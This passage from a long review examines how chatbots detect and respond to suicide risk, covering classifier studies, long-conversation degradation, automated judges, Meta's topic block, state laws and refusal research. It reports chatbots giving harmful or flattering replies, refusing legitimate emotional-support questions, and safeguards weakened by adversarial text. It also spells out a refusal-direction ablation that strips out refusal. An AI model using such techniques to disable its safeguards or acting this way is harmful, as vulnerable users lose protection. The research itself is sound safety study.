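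SR-BERT's results on chats with no explicit suicidal terms are more relevant to trajectories. Its F2 score, a variant of F1 that penalizes missed cases more heavily, rose from about 0.27 after a fifth of the messages to about 0.53 at the end. A version without the extra training reached about 0.35. So a detector can pick up risk that no single phrase reveals, but it does so late and misses much of it.

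These results are also circular, because the counselors who supplied the labels also wrote some of the messages that SR-BERT takes as input. Counselors tend to ask more questions when they suspect suicide risk, so SR-BERT may partly detect the counselor's suspicion instead of the help-seeker's state. A detector attached to a chatbot that never asks about suicide would not have these questions as a signal.

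Imminent risk was much harder to identify. The version that found the most cases had a sensitivity of 61% (about 14 of the 23 cases in the test set) and a PPV of 40%. Twenty-three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate of sensitivity. An expert who reviewed the missed imminent cases pointed mainly to short chats that the help-seeker had broken off abruptly, which contain almost no context for a classifier to use.

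*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, by Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, studied a German crisis line for young people. Three trained raters labeled 1,348 sessions as not suicidal, showing suicidal ideation, or showing "advanced suicidal engagement", which included considering a method, preparing for an attempt or having made one. Like SR-BERT, the paper's classifier represents each message separately and then processes the sequence. Its average AUC was 0.89.

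The model separated suicidal from non-suicidal sessions almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98 for the non-suicidal group. It was much worse at judging severity, with an F1 of 0.68 for ideation and 0.71 for advanced engagement. The first task may have been too easy, because the researchers had removed any session with suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm from the non-suicidal group. A topic filter might have done nearly as well on it, so judging severity is the better test of whether risk inference adds value.

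Thomas and colleagues also tested an older way of representing words, which reached an AUC of 0.77. Both models processed the whole session in order, so the gap reflects better handling of language rather than added context. The better model's probabilities were poorly calibrated, and the test set had an unrealistic base rate because cases were repeated to make the three groups equal in size. A crisis line would have to recalibrate the model before using its scores to choose a response.

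### Adding earlier posts on Reddit

Studies of Reddit can test longer context, spanning several posts. In *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset*, Li and Zhao (2025) used 500 series of three consecutive posts from r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Two annotators rated the latest post alone and then again after reading the two earlier posts and other users' comments on them. The added context raised the rating in 171 cases and lowered it in none.

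The rating rules made this result almost inevitable, so it is weaker evidence that single posts understate risk than it looks. Any mention of a past suicide attempt, however old, put a user in the highest category. Reading more of a user's history could reveal an attempt but could not cancel one already found. Li and Zhao also found that the share of users in the two highest categories grew as the annotators read more posts, and they suggest that risk was escalating. The same rule would produce that pattern even if nobody's condition had changed.

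They then asked language models to predict the risk level of the latest post from the two earlier ones, with and without other users' comments. Adding the comments raised F1 from 0.57 to 0.60 for GPT-5 and from 0.63 to 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.47 for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. With 500 cases, gains of two or three points could be due to chance. The drop for Qwen3-4B suggests that extra text can also distract a model.

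Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*, looked for risk before users disclosed it. They compared 500 Reddit users who later posted on r/SuicideWatch with 500 who had never used a mental health forum. For the first group, the models used only what users had written before their first r/SuicideWatch post, usually about ten posts in other forums. Psychologists who checked 150 of these histories found no explicit suicidal content in 87% of them.

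The best model was 95.5% accurate. Adding posts by people the user often interacted with improved detection by an average of 10%. A chatbot doesn't have posts from a user's contacts, but the user's own posts are comparable to a chat history.

The accuracy is hard to interpret because the comparison group, people who have never visited a mental health forum, differs from future r/SuicideWatch users in many ways. The model may have learned to recognize general unhappiness or certain hobbies. A fairer test would compare depressed people who later disclose suicidal thoughts with depressed people who do not. Even if sensitivity and specificity were both 95.5% among chatbot users, the positive predictive value (PPV) at a base rate of 0.15% would be only about 3%.

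### What a good message-level classifier can do

If context adds only a few points, a better message-level classifier might add more. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter made by the health technology company Verily with general moderation tools from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Eight of the nine authors work for Verily and own a stake in it.

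One test set had 1,800 simulated messages, half describing a crisis such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, abuse or an eating disorder, and half about routine matters such as appointments and insurance. The other set had 794 human-written messages from an NVIDIA safety dataset. Each filter saw one message at a time. The PPVs below assume that 2% of messages describe a crisis.

| Filter and test set | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
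|---|---|---|---|
| Verily, simulated | 99.0% | 99.2% | 72% |
| OpenAI, simulated | 41.9% | 99.9% | 90% |
| NVIDIA, simulated | 75.9% | 75.6% | 6% |
| Verily, human-written | 98.2% | 85.9% | 12% |
| OpenAI, human-written | 88.2% | 89.9% | 15% |
| NVIDIA, human-written | 90.7% | 88.6% | 14% |

On the simulated messages, the Verily filter found more than twice as many crises as OpenAI's tool. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the general tools don't cover all the same types of crisis. The sensitivity of OpenAI's tool ranged from about 10% for one type to 92% for another. The test was also easy, since 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the non-crisis messages included questions about insurance, which are unlikely to be mistaken for a crisis.

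The Verily filter's false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% on the simulated messages to 14.1% on the human-written ones, where its advantage in PPV over NVIDIA's tool disappeared. At the base rate of 0.05% that OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT messages, the filter's PPV would be about 6% with the first false-alarm rate and 0.3% with the second. The hard part is recognizing harmless messages that sound alarming, and a detector may need the rest of the conversation to do that.

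A single message can still contain more information than its topic. In *CRADLE BENCH*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had clinicians label 600 Reddit posts for seven kinds of crisis, including self-harm and both active and passive suicidal ideation, and mark each crisis as ongoing or past. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet each gave exactly the right set of labels for about 82% of the posts. A majority vote of these two models and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised this to 84.5% without any extra context.

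In Byun and colleagues' study, Gemini also returned no result for 14 posts because a filter for prohibited content blocked them. A developer who puts such a topic filter in front of a risk detector may block the messages that most need to be assessed for risk.

### How far the raters agree

All these scores depend on the human labels being right. Researchers check labels by measuring how much raters agree, often with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

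Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the material. In the study by Nelson and colleagues, two clinicians reached a kappa of 0.99 on the simulated messages, most of which were explicit. Li and Zhao report 0.80 for single posts and 0.81 for the latest post with its history. Reading the history changed a third of the ratings of the latest post but barely raised agreement. The psychology students who labeled the Chinese group chats started at 0.57, reached 0.73 after three rounds of revising the instructions, and reached 0.84 to 0.88 in later batches. Some of that improvement may come from learning to apply the same rules, which can raise agreement even if the rules are wrong.

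Real chatbot conversations are harder to classify. Five clinical experts independently rated 200 segments from a deployed mental health chatbot and disagreed substantially about which ones showed a crisis. The researchers then gave one language model five prompts, each more cautious than the last. The share of crises it missed fell from 87% to zero, but it raised more false alarms. Most of its errors were on segments the experts had disagreed about.

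In that study, developers could greatly change the miss rate without adding context, by telling the model to be more careful. Comparisons of detectors with and without context therefore need to hold the false-alarm rate constant, or one detector may look better only because it raises more alarms.

When annotators disagree, random errors in the labels can hide a real gain from context by making good and bad detectors score more alike. A false gain can also appear if annotators routinely treat a sad conversation as evidence of suicidal thoughts and the model learns to do the same.

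Checking labels against models' answers can introduce another bias. In the study by Byun and colleagues, a psychologist reviewed 131 of the 600 posts because their original labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. The review probably corrected some human errors, but it didn't cover posts that humans and models had mislabeled in the same way, so it may have made the models look slightly too accurate.

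### How much context adds, and where

I estimate from these studies that context raises F1 by about three points when strong general-purpose models classify a message that already contains a warning sign. For weaker models and models trained on the task, the gain is more often five to nine points. Context can also slightly reduce both false positives and false negatives. In the Chinese group chats, it raised GPT-5's average PPV from 71.3% to 73.1% and its average sensitivity from 68.6% to 71.2%.

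The gain from context should be smallest for plain statements such as "I want to kill myself", which a good message-level classifier already catches. It should be larger for vague remarks, jokes, slang, and short replies that make sense only with the question they answer. SR-BERT's steady improvement on chats without explicit terms supports this, though the counselors' questions may account for some of it. Some cases remain hard to classify even with the whole conversation. When Wang and colleagues examined 469 mistakes by a Gemma model, 205 fell into one category, mostly because users had joked or vented in suicidal language.

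A gain of a few points is not enough to justify replacing message-level classifiers with conversation-level ones. A developer can run both, let either trigger a mild response such as a banner, and require stronger evidence for anything intrusive.

These studies provide the least evidence about people whom a topic filter turns away by mistake. The harmless messages in the Verily test set were about appointments and insurance, the Reddit comparison group avoided mental health forums, and the German study removed suicidal content from its non-suicidal sessions. The Chinese group chats provide the most relevant evidence, because 35% of the segments used warning words in an irrelevant way, and six leading models that saw the whole segment recognized 73% to 92% of these. But these segments were mostly everyday remarks, news and gaming slang. None of the studies measured whether context helps a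 detector tell a novelist or a nursing student from someone in danger.

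## Experiments with long conversations

Most of the conversations in the classifier studies were short. The Chinese group-chat segments averaged 19 messages and the Israeli crisis chats about 50, whereas Adam Raine used ChatGPT for months. OpenAI has admitted that safety training can degrade in long exchanges like his.

A longer conversation gives a detector more evidence about the user, but it also contains more irrelevant text, which could make a warning sign easier to miss. The chatbot's replies may also get worse as the conversation goes on, regardless of the user's state.

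### One statement among hundreds of turns

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, ran a preregistered test of whether models miss warning signs that come late in a conversation. They took 400 clinician-validated statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without, and inserted them 0 to 200 speaker turns into eight transcripts, five from psychotherapy and three synthetic. Then 49 language models and eight clinicians did the same yes-or-no task of detecting suicidal ideation. The models gave about 1.4 million answers.

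F1 fell with conversation depth in every family of models. Larger and newer models did better but also declined. The clinicians' mean F1 was 0.86 at both 0 and 200 turns.

Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models beat the clinicians' score at 200 turns because they had started from a higher level. Although the study is good evidence that long conversations make models worse at this task, it offers little support for the claim that the best models are worse at it than professionals.

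Kalinich and colleagues also tested 12 of the top models at up to 1,500 turns, with different kinds of conversation before the statement. The content of the conversation, not its length alone, explained the changes in F1. F1 dropped most after adversarial text, which is written to weaken a model's safeguards.

Repeating the instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in therapy transcripts, recovering 89% of the loss, and by 0.08 in the adversarial condition, recovering only 38%. Dividing the gains by these percentages gives losses of very roughly 0.13 and 0.21, but the results aren't exact because the figures are medians.

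If a reminder restores most of a model's accuracy, the model was still able to interpret the statement, but the original instructions had lost some of their influence. This is easy to fix in a separate detector, which can get fresh instructions every time it runs, but harder in a chatbot that must notice danger while doing another task, such as helping with homework.

This experiment tests whether a model can find one statement in a transcript. The inserted statement alone determines the answer, and the rest of the transcript is a distraction. A classifier that reads each message separately would do equally well at turn 0 and turn 200. Conversation-level risk inference is nearly the opposite task, because the answer may depend on many messages that mean little individually. The study therefore measures how long context can hurt a model's performance, but not how it can help.

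### Adding up small signs

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, come closer to testing risk inference. They worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each scenario has five cues, such as lost sleep or missed classes, that are meant to be worrying together without any one of them amounting to a crisis.

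All nine scenarios use the same 21-turn conversation, in which the user asks for help with everyday tasks such as answering a friend or making dinner from leftovers. The researchers either put all five cues into one message at turn 21 or spread them over the conversation. They compared the reply at turn 21 with the support workers' standard. A good reply finished the task and gently suggested support in the mildest scenarios, but paused the task to address the concern in the most serious ones.

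Every model received the same scripted user messages. The table shows how often the models' replies met the standard in more than 7,400 conversations.

| Models | Cues in one message | Cues spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

The same information had almost no effect on the first four models when it arrived gradually. The conversation fit within every model's context window, so context length can't explain the failure. The Claude models show that the task is possible, although even Claude Opus 5, the best of the six, fell short in 13% of the conversations with scattered cues. A topic filter would have little to match in these conversations.

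The scores measure replies, which are only indirect evidence of what a model inferred. A model might detect the pattern and still just answer the question about dinner, especially when the latest message looks harmless. The scores also cover only users who had something wrong. A chatbot that expressed concern to everyone who slept badly might score well, so a developer would also need to know how often the models express concern to users who are just tired.

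Peart and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues that found a similar effect for suicide risk. The three assistants in the experiment intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when they saw each message in isolation, 87.5% when a single prompt contained all the messages, and 50.0% when the messages arrived over five turns. Seeing the earlier messages as previous turns improved the rate less than a fifth as much as seeing them all in one prompt.

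A dedicated detector may be better at combining signs of risk than a chatbot that is also doing another task. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) describe a detector they built to work outside the chatbot. Nearly all of them work for Sword Health, a digital health company. A small classifier reads each new message together with all the earlier turns. If it flags the message, a second model checks whether the danger is real or the user is exaggerating, speaking in metaphor or describing the past. If the second model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot a clinical protocol to follow in its reply.

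The researchers tested detection on 400 simulated conversations that psychologists had labeled. For self-harm, the system had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 100%. It also wrongly flagged 15% of the safe conversations, but always for risk of harm to other people. Its accuracy did not fall detectably as conversations got longer, but the longest group started at 19 turns and had only 47 conversations, so this result doesn't conflict with a decline over 200 turns.

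The system was less accurate about when risk appeared. In the 264 conversations with any risk, its first alarm came on the same turn as the psychologists' in 55% of cases and at least two turns late in 21%. The psychologists also often disagreed with each other about timing. When more than one saw risk in a conversation, they placed its start on the same turn 61% of the time and more than one turn apart 25% of the time. This fits Morrin's point that risk can build without a single tipping point, and it means no detector could match every clinician's timing.

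The protocol raised the estimated chance of a proper response to risk from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B.

### The user's risk and the chatbot's drift

User risk is the danger a person is in. Chatbot drift is a worsening of the chatbot's replies over a conversation. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot may become increasingly flattering toward someone who is safe, or reply carefully throughout while the user's condition gets worse. Many studies of how "risk" develops in long conversations measure drift.

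In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots. A language model played a user with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or permission for something risky. Another model scored the chatbot's side of each exchange from 1 (no concerning behavior) to 10 (clearly harmful).

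Concerning behavior increased as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis and more gradually for those with depression. The conversations fell into four patterns: little concerning behavior throughout, a gradual rise, an early rise that lasted, and a rise followed by recovery. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

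The increase doesn't show that length itself makes chatbots worse. No conversation lasted more than ten turns, and the simulated users, who were told to steer the chatbot toward a safety failure, may have pushed harder as they went on. In one follow-up experiment, the researchers took the first reply that scored at least 7 and replaced the user message just before it with a calmer one. The chatbot's new reply was much less concerning, so the most recent message had a large effect on the reply.

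A second experiment showed that bad replies also lead to more bad replies. The researchers replaced the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in the original conversation, with no clear sign of the effect fading. The improvement was small, but it came from changing one message.

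Weilnhammer and colleagues say that their framework is for auditing models, not for predicting risk in individuals. Akpinar and colleagues also keep the two apart by examining only the chatbot's replies. They look for eight behaviors, including presenting the chatbot as better than human relationships and promising to agree with the user whatever happens. Their best detector flagged at least one of these behaviors in 14.9% of replies in the delusion-linked chats, compared with 1.5% in a broad sample of ordinary chats. The behaviors recurred from one reply to the next, and a reply with one of them contained others 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as expected by chance.

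Akpinar and colleagues focus on replies because developers can change them directly and because this limits the use of people's private messages. They warn against treating a detection as evidence that any particular user has come to harm. None of the eight behaviors is about self-harm, so a chatbot could give a dangerous answer about it without triggering the detector.

Still, monitoring drift is an alternative to both blocking the topic and judging the user. A developer can stop a chatbot from endorsing despair without knowing whether the user is suicidal. False alarms also do less harm when monitoring is used this way, because the user loses a bad reply instead of getting an unwanted phone call.

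### Recognizing risk and replying badly

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) separately scored the user's risk, the chatbot's recognition of it and the chatbot's behavior. They collected 960 conversations of 20 turns through the public interfaces of chatbot products, including two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI, which offer users an ongoing relationship with a character. Each of six simulated users appeared in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan.

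An automated judge looked for nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as validating harmful beliefs or replacing human contact. The table combines the two versions.

| Product | Conversations in which it recognized the risk | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | 44–58% | 77–93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 17% |
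| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10% |

Grok recognized the risk about as often as Claude did but behaved badly about eight times as often. Among the four general-purpose chatbots, recognizing the risk was only weakly associated with giving fewer harmful replies. As the danger increased from suicidal thoughts to a suicide plan, the share of Grok's conversations with at least five harmful behaviors rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23% to 10%.

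GPT-5.5 almost always recognized risk in these openly suicidal users, but it was one of the four models that met the support workers' standard in at most 6% of conversations with scattered cues. The two studies use different standards and cover different problems, but developers still shouldn't assume that good results with users who say they are in danger will carry over to users who reveal it through scattered cues.

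The exact percentages are uncertain because one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, judged every conversation, including those with OpenAI's own GPT-5.5. Six experts reviewed the category definitions, but that does not verify the judge's ratings. The differences between the best and worst products are large enough to remain even if the judge made modest errors.

*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) reports a similar gap between detecting risk and responding to it. A language model that interviewed simulated psychiatric patients detected safety concerns more often than clinicians did, but followed up on them less than half as often. In most runs, the model changed the subject after the patient disclosed passive suicidal ideation, and this kind of withdrawal may itself do harm.

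### How well an automated judge agrees with clinicians

Nearly all the audits use a language model as judge, because clinicians can't read thousands of transcripts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* checks the judge used in VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of an AI.

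The clinicians' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.77. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, agreed with the clinicians' majority rating at 0.81, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. GPT-4o's higher figure doesn't mean it is better than a clinician, because a majority vote removes some individual errors and is therefore easier to agree with than a single person. When the researchers treated GPT-4o as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

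The judges were less reliable on the most serious failures. Depending on the model, they matched 77% to 85% of the clinicians' majority ratings of "high potential for harm". In 27.5% of the clinicians' own disagreements, one clinician chose that rating while another chose "best practice", the top mark. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may therefore be cases with no settled right answer.

Clinicians agree even less about single exchanges. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, scores for the same exchange had a correlation of 0.41 between two clinicians and 0.49 between a clinician and the automated judge. The judge was about as reliable as one clinician, but neither was very reliable.

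The most common serious failure in VERA-MH was not checking whether the user had suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. GPT-4o, as judge, found this failure in half of the 90 conversations. Ursula Whiteside made the same criticism of the replies to Sophie Rottenberg. The chatbots tested were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3, so newer models may do better.

VERA-MH rates how a chatbot handles risk, and a good score doesn't establish that the chatbot estimates risk accurately. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a later version and warn against using its detection rating alone to judge that accuracy. Their version has 100 simulated users, only ten of whom have no suicide risk. It can therefore reveal many kinds of missed danger, but ten safe users are far too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also treats each conversation independently, so it can't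 detect problems that build up over weeks.

### What simulated users leave out

Simulation allows tests that would be unethical with people in danger, and the simulated conversations often look convincing. Clinicians in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues rated 80% of the simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine. In the VERA-MH validation, clinicians gave the simulated users a median of 4 out of 5 for how they presented their problems and 3 out of 5 for how they communicated. Belli and colleagues caution that there is no established standard of comparison for such ratings. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people often write to chatbots more directly.

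A more serious problem is that simulated users don't reliably behave as specified. In the VERA-MH validation, clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of suicide risk 72% of the time but the intended style of disclosure only 37% of the time. A tester who asks for a reticent user, the kind that matters most for comparing topic filters with risk inference, will often get one who discloses differently.

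Simulated users may also make chatbots look better than they are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on practical tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity, so the AI agents were more successful with them than with people. The tasks did not involve suicide, but the missing ambiguity is relevant because it makes suicidal messages hard to interpret.

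Real users can be far less predictable than simulated ones. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of a mental health chatbot who had a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and different levels of danger. Only a reader who knew the code would understand later messages written in it. A researcher is unlikely to invent a simulated user like this.

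Simulated users also make it difficult to compare chatbots. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) points out that a simulated user reacts to each reply, so conversations that start out identical soon diverge. If one chatbot's user becomes more distressed, the chatbots' later replies are no longer answers to the same messages. Peart and colleagues avoided this by using a script, but a scripted user can't calm down after a good reply or stop writing after a bad one.

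*SimAI* (2026) simulates vulnerable users with models of how psychological symptoms interact, and acknowledges that its safety estimates are only as good as the simulation. Even an excellent simulation would not measure whether a reply helped a real person stay alive.

The outside audits also use short conversations of 30 turns or fewer, while Rottenberg's log ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own long-conversation tests. VERA-MH gives each simulated user a fixed level of risk for the whole conversation. Coppersmith and colleagues found that real suicidal intent can rise and fall within an hour, so a detector could pass such a test even if it couldn't detect changes in a person's risk.

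## What blocking the topic prevents and what it costs

Chatbots often respond badly to danger even when they recognize it, and their safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. The obvious remedy is to stop them from discussing self-harm at all. The value of that policy depends on how much more harm it prevents than a narrower rule would, and on what happens to the people who are turned away.

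### The case at full strength

A block is easy to audit. A tester can send a few hundred messages about suicide and count the replies that aren't refusals, without having to judge whether a reply was supportive enough or asked the right question. Clinicians disagree about such judgments, as the VERA-MH validation showed. A parent or a court can also understand a block and see when it has failed.

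A topic block also doesn't require inferring a user's state of mind. Users who mention the subject get the same answer whether they hide their intent or state it, so someone who sounds calm doesn't get weaker safeguards. The company doesn't have to keep records of users' mental states.

The best argument for blocking the whole topic is that it leaves a margin for error. Enforcing a rule against dangerous details requires judging every reply, and a wrong judgment can give those details to someone who will act on them. A topic filter that misjudges where the topic ends will usually just refuse a harmless question.

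Current models let harmful material through. Stamatis and colleagues took ten prompts about self-harm and suicide from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and ran them repeatedly on six general-purpose models and on Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. An automated judge rated 12% of GPT-5's replies, 29% of GPT-5.2's and 44% of GPT-5.1's as potentially harmful. It gave the same rating to 0.4% of replies from Ash, which rarely gives direct answers about suicide. Although four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, the gap is large.

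In the same study, every model refused or safely redirected nearly 100% of a separate set of plainly unsafe requests. This included the GPT-5 models, which freely answer harmless questions about suicide, so a rule narrower than a topic block can catch nearly all such requests. The ten campaign-group prompts were presumably less blatant. If so, a topic block adds little protection against blatant requests and much more against those a model might misclassify as harmless.

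Defenders of blocking can argue that delaying access to dangerous information may be enough to save lives, even if anyone can find it elsewhere, since Coppersmith and colleagues found that elevated suicidal thinking often passes within hours. How many lives a delay saves depends on how quickly people find the same details elsewhere. This argument supports withholding details, but it gives no reason to turn away a user who writes that her own thoughts frighten her.

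### Meta's rule for teenagers

The best-known topic block is Meta's. In 2025 the company said it was training its chatbots "not to engage with teens" on self-harm, suicide and disordered eating, and to guide them to expert resources instead. According to Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm*, the rule covered teenagers in English-speaking countries, and Meta described it as an extra precaution "for now". The day before, the Washington Post had reported on a study in which Meta AI coached teenagers' accounts on these subjects. Meta was therefore replacing some very bad replies with refusals, which is much easier to defend than replacing good ones.

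In NDTV's *Meta To Block AI Chatbots From Talking About Suicide, Self Harm*, Andy Burrows, head of the Molly Rose Foundation, welcomed further safety measures but said robust testing should come before a product's release, "not retrospectively when harm has taken place".

In January 2026 Meta went further and paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide. Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, reports that the planned replacements will stick to topics like education, sport and hobbies. A list of permitted subjects is stricter than a list of forbidden ones because it also excludes subjects nobody thought to forbid.

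By July 2026 Meta was moving away from blocking the topic in its main assistant. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes an assistant that directs teenagers to helplines and encourages them to contact a parent or another trusted adult. More than 75 clinicians had reviewed its replies to hundreds of prompts, and Meta was using their feedback to make sure it acknowledges a teenager's feelings and "doesn't shut the conversation down too abruptly". Parents can choose a stricter setting in which it declines a broader range of prompts.

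The July statement doesn't mention the 2025 rule, so it is unclear whether the rule is still in force. The statement describes something closer to a careful reply with a crisis referral than to a block. Meta's approach also relies on detection, since the company now alerts supervising parents when a chat suggests that a teenager may be at risk. *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta extended a related alert to Facebook searches in October. Meta gives no figures on how teenagers fared under the 2025 rule, so we can't tell whether it softened its approach because refusals were doing harm or because clinicians disliked them.

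A filter can also allow harmful conversations while blocking legitimate ones. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that Meta AI would engage with eating disorder behaviors but refused to help with legitimate questions about friendship or emotional support. This shows that a high refusal rate is poor evidence that a chatbot is refusing the right things, though the test didn't isolate the effect of the 2025 rule.

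### What the laws require

US states have mostly required chatbots to detect self-harm risk and refer users to help, not to avoid the subject. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that 12 states had passed by September 2026. All 12 require a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and referring the user to crisis or mental health services. A chatbot that gave a helpline number might satisfy such a rule whether it refused to discuss the subject or kept talking.

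Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law, the most specific of the three, requires providers to use clinical best practices to establish how the chatbot will offer "additional intervention" to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting crisis resources. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026). A fixed refusal would fit this requirement poorly, because repeating the same message isn't an additional intervention.

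Some rules for minors come closer to requiring a block. From 2027, Connecticut will bar companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. New York's law, in force from January 2027, bars 12 categories of unsafe features for minors. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* lists encouraging self-harm among them, which is much narrower than discussing it. Still, a company held responsible for whatever its chatbot is capable of has a reason to block the whole subject, since a refusal is easier to defend in court than a reply.

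A California law gives companies a reason to do more than block the topic. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes the law, which is named after Adam Raine and which the governor signed in September 2026. It limits how long minors can use chatbots, requires built-in mental health resources, and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Blocking the topic isn't enough to meet the last requirement, because the operator must also tell a threat from a homework question.

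### Refusing less and replying better

The argument for blocking assumes that people lose little when a chatbot refuses. That depends partly on what the chatbot would have written instead. To test this, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight language models about 3,200 social media posts, mostly disclosures of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The posts came from three datasets: 1,504 from the Reddit forum r/SuicideWatch, 1,500 from a self-harm detection dataset, and 243 from X.

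In a two-by-two design, each model answered each post with or without labels describing its suicide-related content, and with or without a protocol developed with clinicians. The protocol contained instructions for acknowledging the disclosure, checking on immediate safety and helping the person reach support, at three levels of concern. An automated judge checked for refusals, including replies that gave only a referral or a disclaimer. Another checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring what the person had written, giving false information or agreeing with a harmful belief. A reply with at least one fault counted as risky.

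Without labels or a protocol, only three of the eight models refused often. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5% to 19%, and GPT-4o mini 3% to 7%. Risky replies were far more common than refusals. On the Reddit posts, 18% to 64% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model.

Giving the models labels that described the posts made them more willing to engage but no safer. With labels alone, Llama's refusals on the Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Risk rose significantly in four of the eight models on that dataset and fell significantly in none. With labels, Gemma-3-27B ignored fewer disclosures on X, but its rate of inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%, partly because it recommended irrelevant resources or escalated too far. These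 results suggest that better detection alone will not fix the replies.

The clinicians' protocol worked much better. Without any labels, it significantly reduced risk in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and it also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. With both the protocol and labels, risk fell in all 24 combinations, to between 1.9% and 3.3% on the Reddit posts.

Goel and colleagues then suppressed refusal inside two of the models. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers averaged these vectors for ordinary harmful requests and for harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide. The difference between the averages gives a "refusal direction", *d*, which they scaled to length 1. To suppress refusal, they removed the part of each internal vector *h* that points that way:

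new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

Phi-4-mini then refused 12% of ordinary harmful requests instead of 95%, and Llama refused 2% instead of 87%. The change also cut refusals of people disclosing suicidal thoughts, which suggests that these refusals come partly from the same mechanism as refusals of harmful requests. The table shows results for a subset of Reddit posts, half of which the model had refused in the main experiment.

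| Condition | Phi-4-mini: refused | Phi-4-mini: risky | Llama: refused | Llama: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35% | 45% | 34% | 48% |
| Refusal suppressed | 19% | 71% | 0.3% | 72% |
| Labels and protocol | 1.7% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

Across two models and three datasets, suppressing refusal raised the share of risky replies in five of six comparisons and left it unchanged in the sixth. On the Reddit posts, removing a random direction of the same size had much less effect, so tampering with the model doesn't by itself explain the added risk. When the researchers restored part of Phi-4-mini's refusal tendency while keeping the protocol, refusals rose to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of the replies were risky. Most of the protocol's benefit therefore came from better replies rather than fewer refusals.

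This partly supports blocking, because removing refusals without improving the replies may well make things worse. Refusing could be the less harmful choice for a model that can't do better. But the protocol was only text added to a prompt, and it improved small, cheap models as well as larger ones, so a developer who can add it has a better option than refusing.

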